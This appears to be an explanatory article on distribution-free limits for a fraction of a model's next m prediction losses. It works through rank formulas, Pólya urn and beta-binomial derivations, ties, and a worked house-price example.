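# Distribution-free bounds on the losses of a model's next m predictions

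## What does a bound on a fraction of future losses promise?

A distribution-free loss bound is a statistical limit on the size of a predictive model's errors on future examples. It consists of a number, in the same units as the errors, and a probability that at least a chosen share of the future errors will be at or below that number. "Distribution-free" means that the probability holds whatever pattern the errors follow, whether they cluster around a typical size or include a few very large ones. Statisticians have computed limits of this general kind since the 1940s. Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, proposed one as a routine check on machine-learning models.

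### The setting

The bound applies to a model that has already been fitted to data, such as one that predicts a house's sale price from its location, age and size. The model can be a straight line or a large neural network, because the bound doesn't depend on its inner workings. Once the true answer is known, a loss function gives each prediction a number, with larger numbers for worse predictions. For house prices, the loss can be the absolute error, which is the gap in dollars between the predicted and actual price. Any real-valued loss will do, including one that wasn't used to fit the model.

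The bound also needs a calibration set of n examples with known answers that were not used to fit the model. Fitting lowers the errors on the examples it uses, so those errors would understate future errors. The bound applies to the batch, the next m predictions, whose losses are not yet known.

A small invented data set makes this concrete. Suppose a house-price model has predicted the prices of 20 houses that have since sold. In thousands of dollars and in increasing order, its absolute errors were

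2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 20, 23, 26, 30, 35, 41, 48, 60, 85, 140.

The sample has n = 20 losses, with a mean of 29.85, or $29,850. The k-th smallest value in a sample is its k-th order statistic, and k is that value's rank. The error of 35 has rank 15, and the largest error, 140, has rank 20.

### Why the average is a poor guide

Most evaluations of a model report the average of its held-out losses. That average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss and may be enough for choosing between two models, but it describes the errors on the 20 houses poorly. Thirteen of the errors are smaller than the mean of 29.85, and the median is 18.5. The two largest, 85 and 140, make up 38% of the total, and without the 140 the mean would drop to about 24. A different model could have the same mean by being wrong by exactly $29,850 on every house, with very different consequences for the people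 who rely on it.

Skewed losses like these, with a long tail on one side, are common. Hult and colleagues give skew as a reason to look beyond the mean. In their experiment on Californian house prices, the average error was about $35,000, but the limit for a single new prediction was near $80,000. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *LOCUS*, point to clinical decision support, credit scoring and autonomous systems, where rare but large errors cause most of the harm from automation. People in these settings act on one prediction at a time, so a good average doesn't protect a patient whose prediction is badly wrong.

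Language models show the same problem. Their usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) reports that a heavy tail of high-loss tokens dominates the mean of this loss. When one model was trained to imitate another, giving the tail less weight could improve the generated text, as judged by a language model, while the mean cross-entropy got worse. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) studies how severe a model's mistakes are. Among 21 open-weight language models, 85 of the 210 pairs had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals for the shape of the severity tail, and such differences appear between models of matched accuracy. An error rate does not reflect these differences, because it is the mean of a loss that equals 1 for any wrong answer, however severe, and 0 for a right one.

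One reply is to keep the mean and attach a guarantee to it. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest way to do this, Hoeffding's inequality. If n losses are independent and lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − α the true mean is no more than the sample mean plus √(ln(1/α) / (2n)). For n = 20 and α = 10%, this margin is 0.24. Applying the inequality to the invented house prices requires a ceiling on the errors. With a ceiling of $500,000, the margin is about $120,000 and the bound on the mean is about $150,000, which is more than the worst error in the calibration set. Sharper inequalities and more data would shrink the margin, but the result would still bound only the mean. With no ceiling, Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound. Hult and colleagues wrote that estimating the expected loss was still an open problem for unbounded losses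 that are not independent.

A bound on most of the losses doesn't require a maximum possible loss. An error of $140,000 counts as one error above the bound, and an error of $14 million would count the same. Such a bound concerns a quantile, the value that a stated share of a distribution lies at or below. The median is the 50% quantile. Snell and colleagues treat the mean as one of a family of summaries that are weighted averages of the quantiles. Equal weights on all the quantiles give the mean, and putting the whole weight on one gives that quantile. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) bounds summaries from the same family for a finite batch of m future losses.

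### The guarantee

Choose a share β of the batch, the target fraction, and a failure probability α that is tolerable. The aim is to compute from the calibration losses a limit ℓ for which

P[at least a fraction β of the m future losses is ≤ ℓ] ≥ 1 − α.

Hult and colleagues call such an ℓ a level-α limit, or LAL for short. The quantity 1 − α is the confidence.

The condition looks as though it involves all m unknown losses at once, but it comes down to one of them. Sort the future losses from smallest to largest and write L₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th in order. "At least a fraction β of m losses" means at least mβ of them, and since losses come in whole numbers this is ⌈mβ⌉, which is mβ rounded up. Now look at the ⌈mβ⌉-th smallest future loss. If it is at or below ℓ, so is every loss that precedes it in the order, and the target is met. If it is above ℓ, at most ⌈mβ⌉ − 1 losses are at or below ℓ, and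 the batch falls short. The guarantee is therefore the same as

P[L₍⌈mβ⌉₎ > ℓ] ≤ α.

For a batch of 30 and β = 80%, the loss to bound is the 24th smallest. For β = 95%, 0.95 × 30 is 28.5, which rounds up to 29, so only one loss may exceed the limit. Rounding matters most in very small batches. With m = 2, the loss to bound is the smaller of the two for β = 50% and the larger for any β above 50%.

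α and β are both percentages and are easy to mix up. β is the minimum share of the batch whose losses must stay at or below the limit ℓ, so it sets how many exceedances (future losses larger than ℓ) the user accepts even when the guarantee holds. α is the maximum probability that the guarantee fails. With 30 patients, β = 80% and α = 10%, the guarantee holds if six patients have losses above ℓ and fails if seven do, and the probability of failure is at most 10%. Neither number limits the size of the losses above ℓ, or the number of exceedances when the guarantee fails, which in this example could be anywhere from seven to thirty.

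*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) makes the same two-level statement about the share of m test points whose true answers land inside a model's prediction sets, and calls it a PAC-coverage guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" corresponds to α and "approximately" to β.

Suppose the model in the 20-house example is about to price two more houses, so m = 2, and the user asks for β = 50% at 90% confidence. The formula of Hult and colleagues gives a limit of $35,000, which means that, with probability at least 90%, at least one of the next two errors will be $35,000 or less. The other error could be any size. If the user wants both errors within the limit at the same confidence, the limit rises to $140,000, the worst error in the calibration set. If one of the two is enough and the user accepts 80% confidence, the limit is $23,000.

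The probability in the guarantee is over the random draw of both the calibration set and the batch. If we repeated the procedure many times, each time with 20 new houses, a new limit and two more houses to price, the limit might be 35 in one round and 26 or 60 in others. In at least 90% of the rounds, at least one of the two new errors would be under that round's limit. This is weaker than a 90% guarantee for the particular limit of 35. If the 20 houses happened to be easy to price, 35 is too low and the real chance of failure is above 10%, and we could not tell this from the 20 losses.

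### Exchangeability

The guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, but it requires the sequence of n calibration examples followed by m future ones to be exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. This means that if we knew the n + m losses but not their order, every order would be equally likely.

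Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but the guarantee doesn't require independence. Suppose a street has 22 houses, and a valuer picks 20 at random for calibration and leaves two for later. The draws are dependent because no house can come up twice, so anyone with the full list of 22 errors could work out the last two from the first 20. Yet every order of the houses is equally likely. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) shows this for two cases, A and B, from a population of N. The chance of drawing A and then B is 1/N × 1/(N − 1), the same as the chance of drawing B and then A. Sampling without replacement from a finite population is therefore exchangeable but not independent.

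Data that drift over time break the condition. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) examines the transfer of electricity between two Australian states at 3,444 points in time from 1996 to 1999. It applies conformal prediction, a method that rests on the same assumption and builds an interval around each prediction from the errors on other data. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time but did so only 85.2% of the time, because the transfers were noisier in the middle of the period than at either end. When the researchers shuffled the records into a random order, which makes them exchangeable by construction, coverage rose to 89.9%. Both runs used the same records, so the shortfall came from the order in which they arrived. A company that calibrates its house-price model on last year's sales and applies it after a jump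 in interest rates has the same problem, and it can't mix future sales into its calibration data.

Hult and colleagues require the calibration and future examples to be exchangeable, but let the training data come from a different distribution. A model trained on houses in one city can therefore be used in another, and 20 randomly chosen sales from the new city are enough to compute a valid limit there. If the model predicts poorly in the new city, the calibration errors will be large and so will the limit.

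### Why the size of the batch matters

Hult and colleagues discuss three choices of m. In online learning, where the model may change after every new example, only the next prediction is of interest, so m = 1. A hospital may plan to use a model on the next 30 patients with a rare disease, so m = 30. An online shop makes so many predictions that it makes sense to treat them as an endless stream, so m → ∞.

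The guarantee means something slightly different in each case. With one prediction, β has no effect, because any positive fraction of one loss rounds up to that loss, and the limit covers the next loss with probability 1 − α. With 30 patients, β matters, and so does random variation between batches. Suppose the hospital knew the exact value that 80% of all such patients' losses stay under, and used it as its limit. On average, six of 30 independent patients would exceed the limit, but about 39% of batches would contain seven or more who did and would miss the target. A limit that holds with 90% confidence must be higher to allow for this variation. In an endless stream the variation averages out, and the share of losses under any fixed limit settles at its long-run value. The remaining uncertainty comes from having seen only n losses.

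## How is the bound computed without knowing the distribution?

Apart from one exceptional case, the limit ℓ of Hult and colleagues is one of the calibration losses, so computing it means choosing a rank k. This choice doesn't depend on the sizes of the losses, because whether a future loss is above or below, say, the 15th smallest calibration loss depends only on their order. The order stays the same if we measure the errors in euros or take their logarithms. The calculation needs only the fact that every order is equally likely, which follows from exchangeability. We assume for now that no two losses are equal.

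### Counting the orders

Take a very small case, with three calibration losses and two future ones. Sort all five together and write c for a calibration loss and f for a future one. The result is one of ten patterns:

ffccc, fcfcc, fccfc, fcccf, cffcc, cfcfc, cfccf, ccffc, ccfcf, cccff.

Three calibration losses and two future losses have 5! = 120 possible orders, all equally likely. Swapping calibration losses among themselves, or future losses among themselves, doesn't change the pattern, so each pattern covers 3! × 2! = 12 orders and has probability 12/120 = 1/10.

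Suppose the user wants at least one of the two future losses to be at or below the limit. If the limit is the largest calibration loss, the guarantee fails only in the pattern cccff, which has probability 10%. If the limit is the middle calibration loss, it fails in ccffc, ccfcf and cccff, which together have probability 30%.

The general case has C(n+m, m) equally likely patterns, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Let i = ⌈mβ⌉ be the number of future losses that must stay at or below the limit. The guarantee fails when the i-th smallest future loss is above the k-th smallest calibration loss. Hult and colleagues compute the probability of failure with a counting argument that Fligner and Wolfe used in 1976 for independent draws.

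Let j be the number of calibration losses below the i-th future loss, which then takes place i + j in the combined order. Below it are j calibration losses and i − 1 future ones, and these can form C(j+i−1, j) patterns. Above it are n − j calibration losses and m − i future ones, which can form C(n−j+m−i, n−j) patterns. Any lower pattern can go with any upper one, so the probability of exactly j is

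C(j+i−1, j) · C(n−j+m−i, n−j) / C(n+m, m).

The i-th future loss is above the k-th calibration loss exactly when at least k calibration losses lie below it. Adding up the probabilities for j = k, k+1, …, n gives

a(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(j+i−1, j) · C(n−j+m−i, n−j) / C(n+m, m).

a(k) is the probability that the guarantee fails when the limit is the k-th smallest calibration loss. In the small case, with n = 3, m = 2, i = 1 and k = 2, the sum is (1×2 + 1×1)/10 = 0.3, which matches the result from counting patterns.

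Raising the rank k by one removes a term from the sum, which lowers a(k). The limit is the calibration loss whose rank is the smallest k with a(k) ≤ α. A higher rank would also satisfy the guarantee, but the limit would be larger than necessary.

### The 20 houses

For the house-price model with n = 20 calibration errors and two more houses to price, there are C(22, 2) = 231 patterns. If one of the two new errors must stay under the limit, i = 1 and the terms of the sum are 21 − j, which add up to

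a(k) = (21 − k)(22 − k) / (21 × 22).

Rank 15 gives 6 × 7 / (21 × 22) = 0.091, and rank 14 gives 7 × 8 / (21 × 22) = 0.121. With α = 10%, rank 15 is the lowest rank with a value of at most α. The 15th smallest error is 35, so the limit is $35,000. If both new errors must stay under the limit, i = 2 and the sum becomes a(k) = 1 − k(k+1)/(21 × 22).

| Rank k | Calibration error ($1,000) | Failure probability a(k), one of two must be covered | Failure probability a(k), both must be covered |
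|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23 | 19.5% | 66.2% |
| 13 | 26 | 15.6% | 60.6% |
| 14 | 30 | 12.1% | 54.5% |
| 15 | 35 | 9.1% | 48.1% |
| 16 | 41 | 6.5% | 41.1% |
| 17 | 48 | 4.3% | 33.8% |
| 18 | 60 | 2.6% | 26.0% |
| 19 | 85 | 1.3% | 17.7% |
| 20 | 140 | 0.4% | 9.1% |

The failure probabilities in the table would be the same for any 20 losses, and only the second column comes from the data. Hult and colleagues plot the limit against α in what they call a LAL-curve, so a reader can look up the limit for any confidence level.

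A more obvious calculation gives a limit that is too low. Six of the 20 calibration errors are above $30,000, which suggests that a new error exceeds $30,000 with probability 0.3 and that two new errors both do so with probability 0.3² = 0.09. By this estimate, $30,000 would be high enough for 90% confidence. But the true failure probability of this rule is 12.1%, as the table shows for rank 14. The estimate is wrong because it treats the share of errors above $30,000 in a sample of 20 as the exact share among all houses.

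### Adding the future losses one at a time

The same probability can also be computed by counting the future losses at or below the limit. The guarantee fails when that count is at most i − 1, so knowing the count's distribution is enough. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives this distribution by adding the future losses one by one.

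In this example, the limit is the 15th smallest of 20 calibration errors. The 20 errors divide the number line into 21 gaps, counting the stretches below the smallest error and above the largest. The next error is equally likely to land in any gap. Six of the gaps are above the limit, so the new error is above it with probability 6/21. If it lands there, it splits one of the upper gaps in two, leaving 15 gaps below the limit and seven above, so the second new error is above the limit with probability 7/22. The probability that both are above the limit is therefore 6/21 × 7/22 = 0.091, as before.

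In general, the next future loss falls at or below the k-th calibration loss with probability

(k + number of future losses already below) / (n + 1 + number of future losses already added).

This rule describes a Pólya urn. The urn starts with k red balls and n + 1 − k blue ones, and whenever we draw a ball, we put it back along with another of the same colour. Each red draw stands for a future loss at or below the limit. Statisticians have long known that such urns are linked to ordered samples, and Robbins and Whitehead (1977) review the link in *Order statistics and the Pólya urn process*. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, describe the full version, in which the urn starts with n + 1 balls of different colours, one for each gap. Repainting the colours of the k lowest gaps red and the others blue gives the two-colour urn.

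The urn is convenient for larger batches because the order of the draws doesn't matter. Suppose the model is about to price five houses, the user wants at least four of the errors under the limit, and the candidate limit is the 19th smallest of the 20 calibration errors. All five new errors are under it with probability

(19 × 20 × 21 × 22 × 23) / (21 × 22 × 23 × 24 × 25) = 0.633.

If exactly one error is above the limit, it could be any of the five, and each case has probability (2 × 19 × 20 × 21 × 22) / (21 × 22 × 23 × 24 × 25). The five cases total 0.275. Adding the chance that no error is above the limit gives a 0.909 chance that at least four are under it, so a(19) is 0.091. The same calculation for rank 18 gives 0.166, which exceeds 10%, so at α = 10% the limit is the 19th smallest error, $85,000.

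The number of future losses at or below the k-th calibration loss follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters (m; k, n+1−k). Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025), in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, write this distribution as a ratio of binomial coefficients. In the notation used here, the probability that exactly b of the m future losses are at or below the k-th calibration loss is

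C(b+k−1, b) · C(m−b+n−k, m−b) / C(n+m, m),

and a(k) is the sum of this over b = 0, 1, …, i − 1. Their lemma also covers the number of calibration losses below the i-th future loss, which is beta-binomial with parameters (n; i, m−i+1). That is the count j from the earlier proof. The two sums always agree, but one has i terms and the other has n − k + 1, so a person working by hand can pick the shorter.

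*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the derivation that gives the beta-binomial distribution its name. Suppose the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and let p be the share of that distribution at or below the k-th calibration loss. We don't know p, but across calibration sets it follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the loss distribution is. For a fixed p, the number of the next m losses at or below the k-th calibration loss is binomial, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Averaging this binomial over the beta distribution of p gives the beta-binomial.

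The guarantee does not require independent draws, although this derivation seems to. Gazin and colleagues explain that, without ties, every ranking of exchangeable losses is equally likely, as it is for independent losses. Any probability that depends only on ranks is therefore the same in both cases, so the bound also holds for exchangeable but dependent draws, such as those from the street of 22 houses.

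The urn also shows why the shortcut with 0.3² failed. Two future losses are not independent when we compare them with a limit computed from data. If the first new error is above the 15th calibration error, the limit is more likely to be low, so the probability that the second is also above it rises from 28.6% to 31.8%. This effect is very strong with little calibration data. Gazin and colleagues note that for n = 1, the number of future losses on one side of the single calibration loss is uniformly distributed whatever the batch size. In a batch of 1,000, every count from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely.

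Zwart checked the formula by simulating a million calibration sets, each followed by a batch of 100 new predictions. A batch failed if fewer than 90 of its predictions were covered, and the aim was to keep the probability of failure to at most α = 10%. For 100 calibration points, the formula selects rank 95 and gives a failure probability of 9.56%. In the simulation, 9.60% of batches failed. The usual conformal prediction rank for 90% coverage is 91, which is meant to give that coverage only on average, and about 41% of batches failed at that rank.

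Zwart's printed algorithm requires one covered prediction too many when mβ is a whole number. It sets the number of covered predictions to ⌊mβ⌋ + 1 (mβ rounded down, plus one), which otherwise equals ⌈mβ⌉ (mβ rounded up). With m = 100 and β = 90%, it requires 91 covered predictions instead of 90. The probability of covering fewer than 91 at rank 95 is about 14%, so rank 95 would not qualify. However, the published results use rank 95, and their figures match a target of 90. For the 20 houses with m = 2 and β = 50%, the printed rule would require both errors to be under the limit and would return $140,000 instead of $35,000.

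### When no calibration loss is high enough

Sometimes a(k) is above α even for the largest calibration loss. With two houses to price and both errors to cover, the table gives a(20) = 9.1%, so a user who wants 95% confidence can't get it from any of the 20 errors. Hult and colleagues deal with this by adding a rank n + 1 and assigning it the largest possible loss. If the loss is one minus the probability that a classifier gave to the right answer, it can't exceed 1, so the limit becomes 1. An error in dollars has no maximum, so the limit becomes infinite. The guarantee still holds in both cases but gives the user no useful information. Zwart's algorithm instead stops and returns "infeasible", which is harder to overlook.

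The smallest α that a calibration loss can support is the failure probability at rank n,

a(n) = C(n+i−1, n) / C(n+m, m).

At this rank the guarantee fails only if the i-th future loss is larger than every calibration loss, that is, if future losses take all of the top m − i + 1 places in the combined order. The probability is easier to compute as a product of fractions, m/(n+m) × (m−1)/(n+m−1) × …, ending with i/(n+i). If the guarantee must cover all m losses, only the first fraction remains, which for two houses is 2/22, or 9.1%.

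The 2023 version of Hult and colleagues' paper gives a different figure in its proof, where the range of the failure probability starts at 1/C(n+m, m). That is correct only for i = 1, because C(n, n) is 1. For two houses that must both be covered, the printed value is 1/231, or 0.4%, which implies that a finite limit is possible at 95% or even 99% confidence. The highest confidence possible with a finite limit is actually 90.9%. The error doesn't affect the theorem, since the rule moves to rank n + 1 whenever ranks 1 to n all fail.

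This minimum can be a severe restriction. Suppose a hospital has 20 calibration losses and 30 future patients. If at least 24 of the 30 patients' losses must stay under the limit (β = 80%), the smallest possible α is 2.0%. If at least 29 must (β = 95%), it is 30/50 × 29/49 = 35.5%. Whichever of the 20 losses the hospital picks as the limit, it can be at most 64.5% confident that no more than one patient's loss will be above it.

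### Exact confidence

Because a(k) falls in steps, it rarely equals α exactly. In the two-house example it drops from 12.1% to 9.1%, so a user who asks for 90% confidence gets 90.9%. Hult and colleagues point out that without ties the exact value 1 − a(k) is known, so anyone reporting a limit can give the true confidence next to the requested one. For example, they could report "The limit is $35,000 at 90.9% confidence", where 90.9% is the procedure's exact confidence averaged over calibration sets and batches.

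Randomly choosing rank 14 with probability 30% and rank 15 with probability 70% would remove the excess, making the failure probability exactly 10%. But two analysts with the same data might then report different limits, $30,000 and $35,000. Hult and colleagues mention such randomised intervals for quantiles but decided against them because they are harder to interpret.

### Ties

Equal losses are common in practice. An error rate, for example, is an average of losses that are each 0 or 1. Fermanian and colleagues found many ties even with a loss that should vary continuously, one minus the probability that a neural network gave to the correct class. After numerical rounding, their network often gave all its probability to a single class, right or wrong, so many losses were exactly 0 or 1.

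Losses can still be ranked when some are equal. Angelopoulos and colleagues give equal values consecutive ranks, so the order statistics of 3, 2, 1 and 2 are 1, 2, 2 and 3. But the counting argument no longer applies directly, because several patterns of c and f now describe the same sorted list.

To handle ties, each loss gets a random number, which is used only to order equal losses. All n + m losses then have distinct places, every pattern is equally likely, and the i-th future loss comes after the k-th calibration loss with probability exactly a(k). If the i-th future loss is larger than the limit, it comes after the limit in this order. It can also come after the limit when the two are equal, but the guarantee still holds then, because it only requires the loss to be at or below the limit. The probability that the guarantee fails is therefore at most a(k).

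Fermanian and colleagues carry out this argument by adding to each loss a random amount smaller than the smallest gap between distinct losses. Hult and colleagues use a related construction, in which continuous losses become the observed ones when rounded up. In practice, the user computes the limit as before, without breaking ties, because ties can only make it safer than stated.

The bound can be safer than requested, by an amount that depends on how many losses are equal. For a single future loss, suppose no value appears more than t times among the n calibration losses and the new one. Then, by a lemma in *Optimal Transport-based Conformal Prediction* (2025), the probability that the new loss is covered is at most the requested level plus t/(n+1). With 20 calibration losses and no ties, the excess is at most 4.8 percentage points. If as many as five losses can be equal, the limit rises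 to 23.8 points.

A loss with only two values shows the effect of ties for a batch. Suppose a model has answered 20 calibration questions, with a loss of 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, and the user wants at least one of the next two answers to be within the limit at 90% confidence. The rank is again 15. If at least 15 of the 20 answers were right, the limit is 0, so at least one of the next two answers should be right. Otherwise the limit is 1, which covers every answer. The guarantee can therefore fail only if at least 15 calibration answers are right and the next two are both wrong. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and its answers are independent, the probability of this is about 1%, compared with the formula's bound of 9.1%. The probability is highest for a model that is wrong a little more than a quarter of the time, but it is still below 4%. So with ties, 1 −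 a(k) is a minimum for the confidence, not its exact value.

### The procedure

The user should choose m, β and α before looking at the calibration losses. Someone who sees the table for the 20 houses and drops from rank 20 to rank 19 because $140,000 looks bad has used the data to choose the rank, so the stated probability no longer applies. For larger samples, it's better to use the beta-binomial function in a statistics package, because the binomial coefficients become enormous (C(200, 100) has 59 digits). Rounding errors can also make ⌈mβ⌉ wrong. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 100 × 0.55 comes out slightly above 55, so the ceiling is 56 instead of 55.

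1. Choose the batch size m, the target fraction β and the allowed failure probability α, and set i = ⌈mβ⌉.
2. For k = 1, 2, …, n, compute a(k), the probability that a beta-binomial variable with parameters (m; k, n+1−k) is at most i − 1. Stop at the first k with a(k) ≤ α.
3. If no k qualifies, report that the calibration set is too small for this request. The only valid limit is the largest possible loss, which may be infinite.
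4. Otherwise, sort the n calibration losses and report the k-th smallest as the limit, with confidence 1 − a(k). Describe this confidence as exact if the losses cannot tie and as a minimum if they can.

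## Does the bound tighten as the batch grows?

A larger batch often has a lower limit than a smaller one with the same β and α, but there are many exceptions. The formula for the rank is simplest for a single prediction and for an endless stream.

### A single prediction

With m = 1, β has no effect, because there is only one loss to cover. It is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 gaps that the calibration losses create, and n + 1 − k of those gaps lie above the k-th calibration loss, so

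a(k) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1).

This is at most α when k is at least (n+1)(1−α), so the rank is

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

For the 20 houses at 90% confidence, 21 × 0.9 is 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the limit is the 19th smallest loss, $85,000. Hult and colleagues show that without ties the failure probability lies between α − 1/(n+1) and α, because rounding up adds less than one to the rank. Here it is 2/21, or 9.5%. As the calibration data grows, the limit approaches the 1 − α quantile of the losses.

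### An endless stream

For very large m, it is easier to reverse the urn from the previous section, starting with the m future losses in order and adding the calibration losses one at a time. The first calibration loss falls below the i-th future loss with probability i/(m+1). The second does so with probability (i+1)/(m+2) if the first did, and i/(m+2) if it didn't. When m is in the millions, all three fractions are almost exactly β, so where one calibration loss falls has almost no effect on the probability for the next. In the limit, each of the n calibration losses independently falls below the β-quantile of the stream with probability β, so the number that do is binomial. The University of York's *Confidence interval for a median and other quantiles* uses the same binomial count to find a confidence interval for a quantile.

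The guarantee fails when at least k calibration losses fall below that quantile. The limit therefore uses the smallest k for which a Binomial(n, β) count reaches k with probability at most α, which is

k = 1 + the (1 − α)-quantile of a Binomial(n, β) count.

Hult and colleagues prove this by applying Stirling's approximation to the factorials in a(k). For the 20 houses with β = 50%, a binomial count is at least 14 with probability 5.8% and at least 13 with probability 13.2%, so at 90% confidence the rank is 14 and the limit is $30,000. Statisticians call this kind of limit a tolerance limit.

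The formula requires an exchangeable sequence that could go on forever. It doesn't apply to the street of 22 houses, because only two houses are left after calibration. The formula for m = 2 is the right one there.

### The California housing experiment

Hult and colleagues compared the two extremes with a batch of 30, using 1990 census data on 20,640 blocks in California. Their model predicts the median house value in a block from eight features, including its location, the age of its houses and its residents' income. They fitted it to 15,000 blocks, drew another 150 at random for calibration and measured the absolute error in dollars. The table gives their limits at about 90% confidence, which they read from plotted curves, and the rank the formulas give for each limit.

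| Batch | Share to cover | Limit | Rank among the 150 calibration losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prediction | the one loss | about $80,000 | 136 |
| 30 predictions | 80% | about $70,000 | 132 |
| endless stream | 80% | about $60,000 | 127 |

Hult and colleagues treated the data set's 5,490 leftover blocks as an endless stream. This simplification is safe because the rank is 127 in both cases.

The limit falls partly because a quantile of a large batch varies less than the same quantile of a small one, which allows a tighter bound. That is their explanation, but the limit also depends on where the quantile settles. For a single prediction, the limit has to be near the 90% quantile of the losses, whatever β is. In an endless stream, the loss to cover is the 80% quantile itself, and the limit only has to exceed it by enough to allow for the small calibration set. Since the 80% quantile is well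 below the 90% quantile, the limit falls. If the user had asked for 95% of the losses at 90% confidence, the limit would have been higher for the endless stream than for one prediction.

Lowering the confidence can reverse the pattern in the same experiment. At 50% confidence and β = 80%, the rank is 76 for one prediction and 121 for an endless stream, because the first limit only has to be near the median loss, while the second still has to be near the 80% quantile. The two limits are equal at about 83% confidence. Hult and colleagues observe that the curve of α against the limit falls more steeply for larger batches, and curves of different steepness can cross.

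### Small batches

For the 20 houses, the limit neither rises nor falls steadily as the batch grows. The table shows the limits, in thousands of dollars, for half of the errors at 90% confidence and for 80% of the errors at 80% confidence.

| Batch size m | Errors to cover (β = 50%, α = 10%) | Rank | Limit | Errors to cover (β = 80%, α = 20%) | Rank | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19 | 85 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
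| 2 | 1 | 15 | 35 | 2 | 19 | 85 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 60 | 3 | 20 | 140 |
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 35 | 4 | 20 | 140 |
| 5 | 3 | 17 | 48 | 4 | 18 | 60 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 8 | 18 | 60 |
| endless | half | 14 | 30 | four in five | 19 | 85 |

With β = 50%, the limit falls from $85,000 to $30,000 overall as the batch grows, but it rises at some of the steps from an even batch to an odd one, such as from two houses to three and from four to five. This happens because ⌈mβ⌉ rounds up. One miss is allowed in a batch of two and also in a batch of three, so the limit has to cover one more error when the third house is added. Adding a fourth house raises the number of allowed misses to two.

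For any β, if one more prediction doesn't raise the number of allowed misses, the limit stays the same or rises, because covering i + 1 of m + 1 losses means covering at least i of the first m. If it does raise that number, the limit stays the same or falls, because covering i of the first m is then enough for the larger batch. The overall trend depends on whether the rises or the falls add up to more. With β = 50%, the limit first reaches its final value of $30,000 at a batch of 22 houses, then rises again at 23.

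With β = 80% and 80% confidence, the limit starts at $48,000 and ends at $85,000. It peaks at $140,000 for batches of three and four, where 80% of the batch rounds up to every house. In an endless stream, rank 18 fails with probability 20.6%, just over the 20% allowed, so the limit moves up to the 19th error. This raises the limit from $60,000 to $85,000 in the last step of the table, because the gap between the 18th and 19th errors happens to be large in this sample.

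### Two sources of variation

The general pattern comes from chance variation in both the calibration sample and the batch. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) describes the two as finite samples that "apply twice".

The beta-binomial distribution accounts for both. Across calibration sets and batches, the share of a batch at or below the k-th calibration loss has mean p = k/(n+1) and variance

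p(1 − p) × (1/m + 1/(n+1)) × (n+1)/(n+2).

The last factor is close to 1, and p is usually close enough to β for β(1 − β) to replace p(1 − p). If we also treat the share as normally distributed, it falls below β with probability α when its mean is z standard deviations above β, where z is the (1 − α)-quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.28 for α = 10% and 0.84 for α = 20%). This gives

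rank/n ≈ β + z·√(β(1−β)(1/n + 1/m)).

The bound is thus the β-quantile of the calibration losses plus a margin. As the batch grows, the 1/m part of the margin shrinks toward zero, but the 1/n part is unchanged.

When researchers test prediction intervals by repeatedly measuring coverage with new calibration and test data, a finite test set adds to the variation from calibration. The results are therefore more spread out than the beta distribution predicts, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats this added variation as negligible once the test set has a million points. With smaller test sets, estimates of how often a calibration set gives too little coverage are biased, according to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and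 Split Conformal Prediction* (2022).

Zwart gives an example with a 90% target, where the bound is the 142nd smallest of 150 calibration losses. The long-run share of cases covered is below 90% for 3.1% of calibration sets, but the share covered in the next 100 cases is below 90% with probability 8.0%. Someone who checked the rule on test sets of 100 and took the result as the long-run failure rate would overestimate that rate by a factor of more than two.

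More calibration data doesn't reduce the 1/m part either. Suppose a user needs 90 of the next 100 losses covered at 90% confidence. Even with unlimited calibration data, the limit would have to be at about the 93% quantile of the losses to allow for random variation between batches. In Zwart's simulations, 41.5% of batches of 100 still failed at the single-prediction rank with 500 calibration points, about the same share as with 100 calibration points.

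Reducing the 1/n part requires more calibration data. Marques F. calculated how much is needed for an endless stream of predictions, using the single-prediction rank at 90% confidence. The calibration set needs 3,448 examples for the share of predictions covered to be between 89% and 91% with probability 95%.

### When the bound tightens and when it loosens

The approximation shows the trend but ignores rounding. For the California data, it gives rank 126.3 for the endless stream, where the exact rank is 127, and 135.4 for the batch of 30, where the exact rank is 132. Most of the gap for the batch arises because at least 24 losses must be covered, which puts the cutoff halfway between 23 and 24, at 23.5 of 30, or 78.3%. Starting from 78.3% instead of β gives 132.9.

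The approximation breaks down for very small batches. With m = 1, it puts the rank at 131% of n, which is impossible. The normal curve poorly describes a share that can only be 0 or 1.

We can still compare the two extremes by using the exact formula for m = 1, where rank/n is about 1 − α. Going from one prediction to an endless stream tightens the bound roughly when

β + z·√(β(1−β)/n) < 1 − α.

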